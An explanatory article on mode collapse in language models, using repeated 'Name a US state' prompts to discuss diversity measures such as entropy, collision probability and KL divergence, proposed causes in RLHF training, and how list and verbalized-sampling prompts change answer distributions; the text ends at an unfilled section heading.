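# Listing US states as a test of mode collapse, and KL divergence from a pretraining corpus as a measure of diversity

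## A question with many right answers, and how the answers are counted

A language model asked to name a US state has fifty correct answers, but it may still reply "California" nearly every time. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model concentrates on one or a few answers even though many others are equally acceptable. They test for it by asking a model such a question many times and counting the replies. They then compare the counts with a standard, which may be equal shares for all fifty states or how often each state's name occurs in a pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a model first learns.

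Asking a model to name a US state stands in for practical tasks in which people sample the same model repeatedly because they want different results. *SimpleStrat* (Wong, Orlovskiy et al., 2024) lists searching among possible plans, estimating a model's uncertainty, and generating data to train other models. Many copies of one reply are of little use for any of these tasks. States make a convenient test because they are far easier to count than plans.

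### From replies to shares

Suppose someone sends "Name a US state" to a model a hundred times, each time in a separate call that doesn't include the earlier replies. In this invented example, the model answers "California" ninety times, "Texas" seven times, "New York" twice and "Toronto" once. Whoever counts the replies has to treat "California", "california." and "I'd say California" as the same answer. Dividing each count by a hundred gives shares of 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, which make up the answer distribution, written Q.

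Real tallies can be more lopsided than that. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 direct replies from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. California accounted for 475 of them (95%), Texas for 24 and Ohio for one. The other 47 states never came up. Every reply was correct, so a person who asked only once would have noticed nothing. Gwern, an essayist who writes about machine learning, argues in *Generative AI mode collapse* that the loss of diversity shows only across a whole body of outputs, so casual use does not reveal it.

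The fifty states form a closed answer set, a finite and known list of all the correct answers to a question. Two simple measures depend on such a list. Coverage is the share of the correct answers that appear at least once in the sample. Precision is the share of responses that are correct. In the invented tally, coverage is 3 out of 50, or 6%, and precision is 99%, because Toronto is not a state. Both measures are needed because a model could raise its coverage by listing place names indiscriminately, and only precision would reflect the wrong answers.

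Coverage also depends on the number of replies. If a model gave each state an equal chance, a hundred replies would still miss some by luck, with an expected coverage of 1 − (49/50)^100, or about 87% (some 43 states). With 500 replies, the expected number of missing states is close to zero. Chance therefore cannot explain the three states in the Claude 4 Sonnet sample, but a coverage of 85% from a hundred replies would not be evidence of mode collapse.

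Wong and colleagues set three conditions for the questions in CoverageQA, their test set: each question must have more than one distinct correct answer, the answers must be equally likely, and a reader must be able to check an answer without hidden context. "Where in England was she born?" fails the last condition because the person asking has somebody in mind. Programming tasks are unsuitable because they have too many valid solutions to list, and good practice favours some solutions over others. For most of their questions, Wong and colleagues drew on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had GPT-4 turn sets of constraints into sentences such as "Name a country located in Europe that uses the Euro as its currency." The resulting 105 questions have an average of 28.7 valid answers each.

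The condition that answers be "equally likely" stipulates that the person asking has no preference between, for example, Ohio and California. Ordinary text doesn't mention the two states equally often, so a test that takes its standard from such text will not treat them as equal.

### Sampling, temperature and training

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one of them. The randomness in a hundred replies comes from these draws. Where researchers can read the probabilities, as Wong and colleagues could with the openly released Llama 3 models, they can compute an answer's share directly. For models that companies offer only as a service, they usually have to ask repeatedly and count the answers.

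Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Each token's probability is raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, higher values flatten it, and lower values sharpen it. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. For example, suppose four one-token answers have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The leading answer's probability becomes about 0.47 at T = 2 and about 0.94 at T = 0.5. Because the same model's answers to the same question can be fairly varied or almost fixed, an answer distribution means little unless the researcher also states the prompt and the sampling setting.

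Raising the temperature is not a good fix for mode collapse because it flattens the probabilities of all tokens, including those that begin wrong answers or nonsense. Wong and colleagues found that GPT-4 placed 87% of its weight on "California". They report that a high temperature reduced the skew only marginally, while it introduced incorrect answers and made the model worse at following the instruction.

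How concentrated the answers are also depends on how developers trained the model. Developers train a base model only to predict text from a large corpus. They make an aligned model by training a base model further on instructions, human preferences or rewards. Everyday chat assistants are aligned models. Researchers mostly report mode collapse in aligned models, though they disagree about which part of the further training causes it.

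Model collapse, a separate problem from mode collapse, occurs when models degrade because developers repeatedly train them on text that earlier models generated. According to work cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), this process removes rare cases from the original distribution.

### Where the term came from

The term is older than chat assistants and comes from work on generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two competing neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into outputs such as images, and the discriminator learns to tell those outputs from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator maps too many of its random inputs to the same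 output. The later name, mode collapse, refers to the modes, or peaks, of a distribution. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the data have several modes and the generator produces samples from only some of them. The generator may also cycle, moving to a new mode each time the discriminator learns to reject the last.

In 2022, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, by a writer using the name Janus, applied the term to language models. It compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and a further-trained one, text-davinci-002. In a test very similar to the US state question, Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability than other numbers. Changing the prompt often changed which number was most likely,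 and a prompt that imitated a Python interpreter made the distribution considerably more even. On another question, raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent.

Janus at first blamed mode collapse in text-davinci-002 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model towards replies that people rate highly. This turned out to be wrong for that model. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports, based on OpenAI's later description of its training methods, that text-davinci-002 had gone through a kind of supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example texts. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, presented early experiments in which the effect was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, some of which had more varied outputs than their base models.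 These posts concern models from 2022, but the correction is still a useful reminder that "mode collapse" describes a behaviour and does not imply a particular cause.

Current definitions of mode collapse share a core idea but vary somewhat. *PRISM* (2026) describes an output distribution that concentrates on a small set of familiar "semantic modes", meaning kinds of answer rather than exact wordings. Skobelev and colleagues say a model shows mode collapse when its responses repeat or resemble one another more often than responses from the population it is supposed to represent. If most people would answer a survey question the same way, a model that gives the majority answer just as often can fit the first description but not the second. For a closed list of equally acceptable answers, the definitions differ only in the standard against which they compare the model's responses.

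### Measures of concentration and distance

Coverage treats a state named once the same as a state named 475 times. To account for how often each answer appears, researchers use measures from information theory and from ecology, where the same formulas describe how many species share a habitat. To illustrate these measures, suppose a model is asked to name a season 100 times and answers "summer" 70 times and each of the other three seasons 10 times. Q is then 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Coverage and precision are both perfect, even though the replies heavily favor summer.

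Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the answers:

H(Q) = −Σ Q(a) ln Q(a)

The sum is over all answers a, and an answer with a share of zero adds nothing. Natural logarithms give the result in units called nats. For the seasons, H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94 nats. A model that always said "summer" would score zero, and four equal shares would give ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats, the maximum for four answers.

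Collision probability is easier to picture. It is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are the same answer:

C(Q) = Σ Q(a)²

Here C = 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52, so asking twice gives the same season slightly more than half the time. If the four seasons were equally likely, C would be 0.25.

Neither entropy nor collision probability is very intuitive when the lists differ in length, so both can be converted into an effective number of answers, which is the number of equally likely answers that would give the same entropy or collision probability. For the seasons, the entropy version, e^H, is about 2.56, and the collision version, 1/C, is about 1.92. Skobelev and colleagues call 1/C the inverse Simpson index. The two values differ because squaring shrinks small shares, so the collision version gives less weight to rare answers. Neither version is the single correct one,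 so a figure for "effective answers" is ambiguous unless its author says which was used.

Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by that of the target distribution. A ratio above 1 counts as mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 counts as over-dispersion, meaning more variety than the target. If the target is equal shares, the seasons example scores 0.52/0.25 = 2.08. They compared four small instruction-tuned models with human answers to three large social surveys. Before any fine-tuning on those surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they scored the similarity of solutions instead of exact repeats, the same models had ratios between 0.74 and 1.64 before fine-tuning. Some aligned models are therefore more varied than the human material on some tasks, so mode collapse has to be measured for each model and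 task.

The ratio already brings in a second distribution, but it compares only the two amounts of repetition. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the distributions answer by answer. The reference distribution is written P:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a)/Q(a)]

This is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares. It is zero only when the distributions are equal. With equal shares as P, the seasons give 0.25 ln(0.25/0.7) + 3 × 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1) ≈ −0.26 + 0.69 = 0.43 nats. Swapping P and Q gives 0.7 ln(0.7/0.25) + 3 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.45 nats, so unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence depends on the order of P and Q. If the reference gives an answer some probability and the sample never contains it, the formula divides by zero and KL(P||Q) becomes infinite.

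The same arithmetic applied to the shares that Zhang and colleagues report for Claude 4 Sonnet shows how far a real case can lie from the toy one:

| Measure | Seasons (invented) | US states, Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4 of 4 | 3 of 50 |
| Entropy | 0.94 nats | 0.21 nats |
| Effective number, from entropy | 2.56 | 1.23 |
| Collision probability | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Effective number, from collisions | 1.92 | 1.11 |
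| KL(P\|\|Q), with equal shares as P | 0.43 nats | infinite, as 47 states are missing |

By either effective number, the fifty states had shrunk to little more than one.

Entropy and collision probability do not depend on which answer is most common. If the seventy replies had been "winter" instead of "summer", both would be the same, and so would the KL divergence from equal shares. But the KL divergence from a reference drawn from text that mentions summer more often than winter would change. Entropy and collision probability measure how concentrated a model's replies are, while KL divergence measures how far they are from a reference.

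## Why a closed list can show mode collapse

A model's answers can be concentrated without mode collapse. A model that always replies "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has an entropy of zero on that question, as it should, because only one answer is correct. Repetition is harder to explain when the question is "Name a US state", which has 50 correct answers.

A closed list such as the US states can show mode collapse because all fifty answers are equally correct and the model knows them all. When people ask for one state in separate calls, the model still returns only a few. Neither error nor missing knowledge explains this, so something else must lead it to give California so much more often than Ohio.

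This reasoning is weaker for open-ended tasks. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked five separate times for a joke about cars gave the same one about a flat tyre each time. Nobody can list all the good jokes about cars, so it is hard to rule out that the model had learned few others, or that the others were worse.

### Checking the premises

Correctness is the easiest part to check, because researchers can compare each reply with the list and compute precision. Zhang and colleagues asked models 40 questions in the style of "Name a US state", each with at least 20 correct answers, and average precision stayed close to 1 with every prompting method they used.

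High precision shows that the replies are correct, but the question determines whether all the possible answers are equally good. "Name a US state" gives no reason to prefer California to Ohio. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) used prompts such as "Name a well-known physicist", which rank the answers to some extent. Einstein is better known than almost any other physicist, so a model that always names him could be giving the best answer.

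A researcher can check whether a model has learned all fifty states by asking it for the complete list. If it names them all in one reply, lack of knowledge cannot explain why Ohio is missing from its other replies. Zhang and colleagues similarly asked Claude 4 Sonnet, whose 500 direct replies had covered only three states, for a probability distribution over the states. The result resembled the frequencies of the names in a pretraining corpus, so the model must have learned more than three states.

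This check matters more for less familiar lists. When Kirsten and colleagues repeatedly prompted Qwen 2.5, a small open model, for people it had not yet listed, 71% of the names it produced were invalid. For example, it listed Aristotle as a well-known woman philosopher. Such a model may give few correct answers because it has learned few others.

The claim that the model returns only a few answers also assumes a sampling setting, such as a temperature of 1, that would give varied answers if the distribution were more even.

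### How typicality bias could sharpen the answers

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the concentration to the people who rate replies for training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. Raters may therefore favour typical text even when a less typical reply is just as good, a tendency Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. They estimate a reply's typicality by the probability a base model gives it, since base models learn to give common text a high probability.

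In RLHF, developers usually train a separate reward model to predict which replies people will prefer, and then train the language model to earn high rewards. Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward for an answer a has this form:

r(a) = u(a) + α ln B(a)

Here u(a) is the answer's true usefulness, B(a) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt and later cancels out.)

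A model that maximised the reward alone could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that training maximises

(average of r(a) under Q) − β KL(Q||B)

where Q is the trained model's answer distribution and β sets the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is part of the training objective here, and has nothing to do with measuring diversity afterwards. Researchers call this kind of training KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

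The best possible Q follows in two steps. Writing out the KL term and gathering everything under one logarithm turns the objective into −β KL(Q||G) plus a constant, where G(a) is proportional to B(a) · exp(r(a)/β). The objective is therefore largest when Q equals G and this KL divergence is zero:

Q(a) ∝ B(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Putting the biased reward into this expression produces the factor exp(α ln B(a)/β), which is the same as B(a) raised to the power α/β. The result is

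Q(a) ∝ B(a)^γ · exp(u(a)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

On a closed list of equally good answers, u(a) is the same for every correct answer, so the last factor cancels when they are compared. Their relative probabilities then depend only on the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ. If α is zero, γ is 1 and the correct answers keep their base-model proportions. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which widens the relative gaps between their probabilities.

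Suppose the base model gives California a probability of 0.10 and another state 0.01, a ratio of 10. The ratio becomes 100 at γ = 2 and 100,000 at γ = 5. If the other 49 states instead split the remaining 0.90 equally, California's probability rises from 0.10 to about 0.38 at γ = 2 and about 0.99 at γ = 5.

This sharpening has the same form as lowering the temperature, with γ in place of 1/T, although temperature acts on each token and γ acts on the whole reply. The amount of sharpening depends on the ratio of α to β, so a weak bias can have a large effect if the penalty is also weak. If α is 0.1, for example, γ is 2 when β is 0.1 and 101 when β is 0.001.

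### Evidence that raters favour typical text

The mechanism works only if α is above zero. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition on HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each reply's correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired replies that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, which gave 6,874 pairs. They computed each reply's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then estimated how well the difference in this average between the two replies in a pair predicted which one raters found more helpful.

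The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. In the fitted model, a reply's chance of winning rises by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality goes from one standard deviation below average to one above. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness statistically, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

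The paper also tests four other preference datasets, using five base models to score a sample of 2,500 pairs from each. The preferred reply was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so the preferred replies may have been more probable partly because they were better. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so the result for that dataset is not direct evidence about human taste.

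None of this shows that raters prefer "California" to "Ohio". The HelpSteer replies are much longer than a state's name, and a rater who prefers familiar phrasing in a paragraph may not prefer familiar states. A reward model might extend the preference from phrasing to states, but the estimates of α don't show whether it does.

The estimates also cannot be put directly into the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the *average* log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a reply of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to a weight of about 0.003 on the total. If β were 0.1, the first weight would give γ = 6.7 and the second γ = 1.03, so the predicted sharpening could be drastic or negligible. For a state name that is a single token, the average and the total are the same, but the estimate still comes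 from a different kind of text.

### Concentration without biased raters

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same optimum but do not assume that raters are biased. They look at the ratio between any two answers:

ln[Q(a₁)/Q(a₂)] = ln[B(a₁)/B(a₂)] + [r(a₁) − r(a₂)]/β

When β is small, even a slight difference in reward can make one answer far more likely than another. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common choice, an answer whose reward is only 0.1 higher than another's becomes more than 10^43 times as likely, if the two were equally likely under the base model. Typicality bias could cause such a difference, but so could any quirk of a reward model. If the reward model scored "California" slightly above "Ohio", the best possible policy would give California almost every time.

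If the rewards are exactly equal, the last term disappears and the two answers keep their base-model ratio, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are normal in training with verifiable rewards, where a program typically gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The conference version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), names equal verifiable rewards and a small β as common settings in which the optimum tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region. With equal rewards, this happens only if the base model already strongly favours one answer. Training would leave a tenfold preference for California unchanged.

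In practice, training can concentrate the answers more than this. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on a closed set of two answers. The model was asked to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model had favoured.

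No person rated these answers, so biased raters cannot be the cause. The formula for the optimum does not fully explain the result either, since equal rewards should have preserved the base model's mixture of the two numbers. Training a model on a limited number of its own samples presumably makes its answers somewhat more concentrated.

Other researchers blame other parts of the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards one answer to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises a "mode-seeking" form of KL divergence, which makes a model settle on some of the likely answers and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition holds for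 models too simple to match the target distribution, but that a flexible model can match a target with many peaks, so the result depends on whether the target has many peaks.

Some of this disagreement is about what "mode collapse" means. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but the proof shows only that any answer with a nonzero probability under the base model keeps a nonzero probability. A model that named Ohio once in a billion replies would meet that condition, and a test with a few hundred replies would still find severe concentration.

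GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which raises the reward of a good answer more the rarer it is under the base model. In the notation above, this amounts to setting α to −β, which makes γ zero, so all good answers receive equal shares. In the task with 1 and 2, many MARA runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and still answered in the correct format.

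Some concentration also arises before training uses any ratings or rewards. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems differed in meaning across successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly released model. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after the next stage, preference training. Typicality bias in preference data could contribute only to the second, smaller drop. Zhang and colleagues list overfitting during supervised fine-tuning and rigid chat templates among the other causes of lost diversity.

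A closed-list test on an aligned model cannot separate these explanations. The replies would look the same whether the model strongly favors California because its base model did, because raters liked familiar text, or because of how the training ran. Testing the base model too would at least separate inherited concentration from concentration added by alignment, but developers of commercial models seldom release the base model.

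### The objection that "California" is always right

A sceptic can accept all the premises and still deny that repeating one answer is a fault. The user asked for one state and received one, and did not ask for a random choice. The calls share no memory, so the model has no record of having already answered "California". A person who always gave the same example would not seem to have forgotten the other 49.

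Without access to its earlier answers, a model cannot deliberately avoid repeating them, but it can still vary its answers by sampling from a broad distribution. If it gave each state a probability of 1/50, two independent calls would produce the same state only 2% of the time, compared with about 90% in the Claude 4 Sonnet sample.

Perhaps the model treats "a US state" as a request for the most obvious example. Kirsten and colleagues tested a similar idea by comparing "Name a well-known computer scientist" with "Name any well-known computer scientist". In 100 ordinary replies, GPT-4o gave 4 different valid names with "a" and 6 with "any", while Gemini 2.5 gave 5 with "a" and 3 with "any". The test covered only two models and one question, but it gives no sign that the word "a" causes the repetition.

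Answering the rest of the objection requires a distinction that Kirsten and colleagues draw between accessible and latent diversity. Accessible diversity is the range of valid answers that people receive under ordinary prompting, including when many people send the same prompt. Latent diversity is the range that a model can produce when deliberately pushed to give different answers. They measure accessible diversity by counting the different valid answers in 100 independent replies to the same prompt. For latent diversity, they count the different valid answers across 100 rounds, starting a new conversation in each round and telling the model to avoid every name it has already given.

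When Kirsten and colleagues asked Llama 4 for a short article about a well-known physicist, all 100 ordinary replies were about Stephen Hawking. When they excluded earlier answers, the model produced 58 valid names. The ratio of accessible to latent diversity is therefore 1/58, or about 0.02, and it is as low as 0.01 for some models and prompts.

Latent diversity is only a rough upper limit, because a weak model may fail to follow the instruction to avoid earlier names. When asked for biographies of computer scientists under this instruction, Qwen 2.5 gave only 2 valid names, far fewer than in ordinary sampling. Kirsten and colleagues did not test US states, but the distinction between latent and accessible diversity applies to them too. A single "California" is a valid answer, but a model that can list all fifty states and offers only three by default has much more latent than accessible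 diversity.

This matters most when many people rely on the same default. Kirsten and colleagues imagine a group of students who each ask a model to write about a famous physicist and all get essays on Einstein. Every essay may be accurate, but the group has learned about only one physicist. Questions with more than one valid answer seem to be common. When Kirsten and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 500 short questions that people had asked ChatGPT, it put about 75% of them in this category.

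One person who needs many different outputs can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 maths questions each by direct prompting, then fine-tuned three smaller models on the questions. The smaller models' average accuracy on maths tests fell from 32.8% to 30.6%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to mode collapse in the questions. Maths questions do not form a closed list, so differences in their quality may also have contributed.

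The objection therefore refutes the claim that "California" is a bad reply. Kirsten and colleagues also say that a standard answer is often appropriate, and that a model should not always maximise diversity. But the objection does not refute the inference from the closed list, which is about the whole distribution of replies and does not require any single reply to be wrong. "California" is fine for someone who needs any valid state to test an address form. But someone who wants 500 varied addresses, and asks for the state in 500 separate calls, may get nearly all of them in California.

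## Asking for one answer, a list, or a list with probabilities

A prompt can ask a model for one US state, for all fifty, or for twenty with a probability beside each. Someone who needs 500 answers can use the list formats to collect them in fewer than 500 calls. The same model can give a state a very different share of the answers under each format, because each format defines its own answer distribution. A diversity score therefore describes a model together with a prompt format.

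### The prompts and the counts

Zhang and colleagues compared several formats, collecting the same total number of answers with each. In their 40-question benchmark, the total was 100 answers per question. For formats that produce several answers at once, they requested 20 per call.

Direct prompting asks the model the same question in 100 separate calls. Each call contains the instruction "Generate a response to the input prompt", followed by a question such as "Name a US State" and a request for the answer alone. The replies are independent draws, so the share that are "California" estimates how likely the model is to give that answer to a single call.

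In list prompting, researchers ask the model for a set number of responses in one call, for example as a Python list. Each state the model writes depends on the states already in the list. Researchers then pool the responses from all the lists and count them.

Multi-turn prompting starts with the direct question, then continues the same conversation with "Generate another response to the original input prompt." The first reply has the same distribution as under direct prompting, but every later reply depends on the conversation so far. The word "another" suggests a new answer but doesn't forbid a repeat. In the benchmark, o3 covered 68% of the correct answers this way and Claude 4 Sonnet only 20%, so Claude must have repeated itself much more.

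In verbalized sampling, a researcher asks a model for several "plausible responses", each with an "estimated probability from 0.0 to 1.0". The researcher can then build an answer distribution from either the list of responses or the stated probabilities.

| Format | Calls for 100 answers | Earlier answers the model can see | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 100 | None | Counts of replies |
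| List prompting | 5 | Those in the same list | Counts of list items |
| Multi-turn prompting | 100, in one conversation | All of them | Counts of replies |
| Verbalized sampling | 5 | Those in the same list, with their probabilities | Counts of list items, or stated probabilities |

In one variant of verbalized sampling, the model reasons step by step before it writes the list. In another, it produces the answers in batches over several turns, and the prompt asks for a "confidence" that indicates how "representative or typical" each response is. Zhang and colleagues tried seven definitions of the number the model attaches to each answer, including a percentage and a negative log-likelihood, on poems and on questions with many answers. No definition was best in every test. They scored only the answers, so the results don't show which definition leads to the most accurate numbers.

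The sampling temperature also affects the formats differently. Zhang and colleagues used 0.7 for all of them, which sharpens the distribution. For two one-token answers, a 10-to-1 preference at a temperature of 1 becomes about 27 to 1. Under direct prompting, this sharpening directly changes each state's share of the answers. If the model lists all fifty states once each, the temperature can change their order but not their shares.

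### What a fully collapsed model would return

An appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* makes three claims about these formats. They rest on the deliberately extreme assumption that the model is fully collapsed, meaning that it always answers a given prompt with the base model's most likely reply. For a list prompt, the reply is the entire list.

To compare the formats, Zhang and colleagues need a rule for getting from a reply to a single answer. With direct prompting, the reply is the answer. With a list, they pick one item at random, each with an equal chance. With verbalized sampling, they pick an item according to the stated probabilities. The probability of an answer a is then

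Pr(a) = Σ Pr(a | L) · Pr(L)

where the sum is over all possible replies L. In a fully collapsed model one reply, L\*, has probability 1, so the sum reduces to Pr(a | L\*). The three claims follow from this:

- Under direct prompting, L\* is a single answer, the base model's most likely one, and it has probability 1.
- Under list prompting, L\* contains k different answers, each with probability 1/k. The result is an equal distribution over the listed answers, which is the best that a list can do.
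- Under verbalized sampling, each listed answer has the probability pᵢ that the model states for it. If every pᵢ equals the base model's probability for that answer, and the list is complete, the result is exactly the base model's distribution.

The claim about direct prompting does little more than restate the assumption, and it is hard to check without the base model. Zhang and colleagues use corpus counts as a stand-in for that model. New York ranks ahead of California at the top of those counts, yet Claude 4 Sonnet nearly always answers "California". Either the counts are a poor guide to the base model's most likely answer, or the claim is wrong in this case.

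The claim that a list can express "at best a uniform distribution" applies only to lists of distinct answers, which is what most list prompts request. A list that allows repeats can express unequal shares. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes 30 survey answers in a row as a string of digits, and the frequency of each digit gives the corresponding answer's share.

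The claim about verbalized sampling matters most, because it is meant to explain why the method should recover the base model's diversity. But the proof shows only that the format *can* represent the base model's distribution. Its key step sets each pᵢ equal to the base model's probability, and the person writing the proof, not the model, chooses those numbers. Since a table of fifty states and fifty numbers can hold any distribution over the states, the same step could set each pᵢ to the state's share of the US population, or to 1/50, and show that verbalized sampling can return those distributions too.

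A collapsed model would write the most likely table for the new prompt. The assumption doesn't guarantee that the numbers in that table match the probabilities of the base model's answers to "Name a US state". They might reflect population, fame, or a tendency to write round numbers, so whether they match is an empirical question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that their choice of pᵢ amounts to assuming a sufficiently accurate model, and they cite their comparison with corpus frequencies as evidence.

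According to the remark, the result also holds approximately when the stated probabilities have small errors. If every stated probability is within ε of the base model's, then so is the probability of every answer drawn from the table. This guarantee can be weak for a list of fifty states, where an equal share is only 0.02. With an ε of 0.02, a table could give 0.02 to a state whose base-model probability is 0.001, a twentyfold error, and still meet the condition.

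The proof also requires a complete list. In the 40-question benchmark, the model gives 20 answers per call, so a fully collapsed model would write the same 20 states five times and leave out the other 30, whatever probabilities it stated.

### What a list guarantees

If a model lists all fifty states once each, every state has a share of 1/50. Ten such lists give 500 answers with the same shares. Their entropy is ln 50, or 3.91 nats, the maximum possible, even if the model would say "California" 95% of the time when asked for one state. The shares are equal because the prompt asks for a complete list without repeats, so they don't measure the model's preferences.

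Shorter lists have a similar effect. If each list contains 20 different states, no state can make up more than 1/20, or 5%, of the pooled answers. The collision probability is therefore at most 0.05 and the entropy at least ln 20, about 3.00 nats. By either measure, the effective number of answers is at least 20, whatever the model. The cap also prevents the pooled shares from matching a reference distribution that gives some state more than 5%.

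Coverage also has a guaranteed minimum. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of the states and always gives the highest-ranked state it hasn't yet used in the current reply. If asked directly for one state 100 times, it names the same state every time, for a coverage of 2%. If asked for five lists of 20, it names the same 20 states in each list, for a coverage of 40%, even though its preferences are the same in both tests.

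Lists can cover more states than independent draws that give each state an equal chance. As calculated earlier, 100 such draws cover about 87% of the states on average. Five random lists of 20 different states all miss a given state with probability (30/50)^5, or about 0.08, so together they cover about 92% on average. A hundred answers from lists are therefore not equivalent to a hundred answers from separate calls. A list's coverage is easier to interpret next to the minimum that its format guarantees, which is 40% here because each list contains 20 different states.

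The guarantee holds only if the model can name 20 different correct answers, so list coverage measures whether the model knows the answers and can write them down without repeats. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that asks for as many valid answers as possible. On 23 questions with fixed answer sets, such as countries in North America, the best of 18 open models covered 96.9% of the answers, and a model picked at random for each question covered 92.7%. Scores this high leave little room to tell models apart. In the terms of Kirsten and colleagues, such a prompt brings out latent diversity, while mode collapse under direct prompting is a lack of accessible diversity.

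*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), a benchmark of random sampling, makes a related criticism of earlier work, arguing that a test which collects all its samples in one response cannot show whether a model can sample independently. A model could write fifty heads and fifty tails in one reply because the earlier flips are in its context and it can balance the tally, yet still answer "heads" in every separate call.

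Asking for a list is still a sensible way to get twenty different states, but it is a mistake to interpret the higher coverage as a change in the model's underlying preferences.

### Stated probabilities and observed frequencies

A single reply to a verbalized sampling prompt can yield two answer distributions. Suppose a model lists the four seasons as summer 0.4, spring 0.3, autumn 0.2 and winter 0.1. These probabilities have an entropy of 1.28 nats. If a researcher ignores them and counts the items, each season appears once, and the entropy is 1.39 nats, the maximum for four answers. Prompting the same model directly for one season might give a third distribution, such as the one in the earlier example, where summer had 70%.

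Zhang and colleagues use both readings in different experiments. For the US-state comparison, they average the stated probabilities over ten trials. For the 40-question benchmark, they count how often each answer appears and discard the stated probabilities, so the benchmark does not test whether those probabilities are accurate. Any advantage of verbalized sampling over plain lists in the benchmark must come from which answers the model listed. The KL divergences from the two experiments are not comparable.

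A program can also use the stated probabilities to draw one answer at random from the model's table. This is the procedure the proof assumes. The probabilities may first need rescaling so that they add up to 1. In one of the paper's examples, the stated probabilities of five coffee jokes add up to only 0.47, because the prompt asks for each joke's probability relative to all possible jokes.

Zhang and colleagues tried this kind of drawing in simulated conversations about donating to charity, where a program chose one of several candidate replies at each turn. They compared the simulated donations with those of real people on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Direct prompting scored 0.390 on average. Choosing among five candidates by their stated probabilities scored 0.246, and choosing with equal chances from a list whose length the model decided scored 0.198. The last two methods also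 differ in the number of candidates, so comparing them doesn't isolate the value of the probabilities, but there is no sign here that the probabilities were essential.

The prompt's phrase "the full distribution" could mean the distribution of the model's own replies, of the answers people would give, or of the text on which the model trained, so it is unclear what the stated probabilities describe. Claude 4 Sonnet's numbers resembled corpus frequencies and were clearly not a forecast of its own direct replies. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how models update probabilities, also describes the paper's check of stated probabilities as a comparison with corpus frequency. Stated probabilities that match corpus frequencies may not match how often the model gives each answer when sampled.

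### Whether models sample what they state

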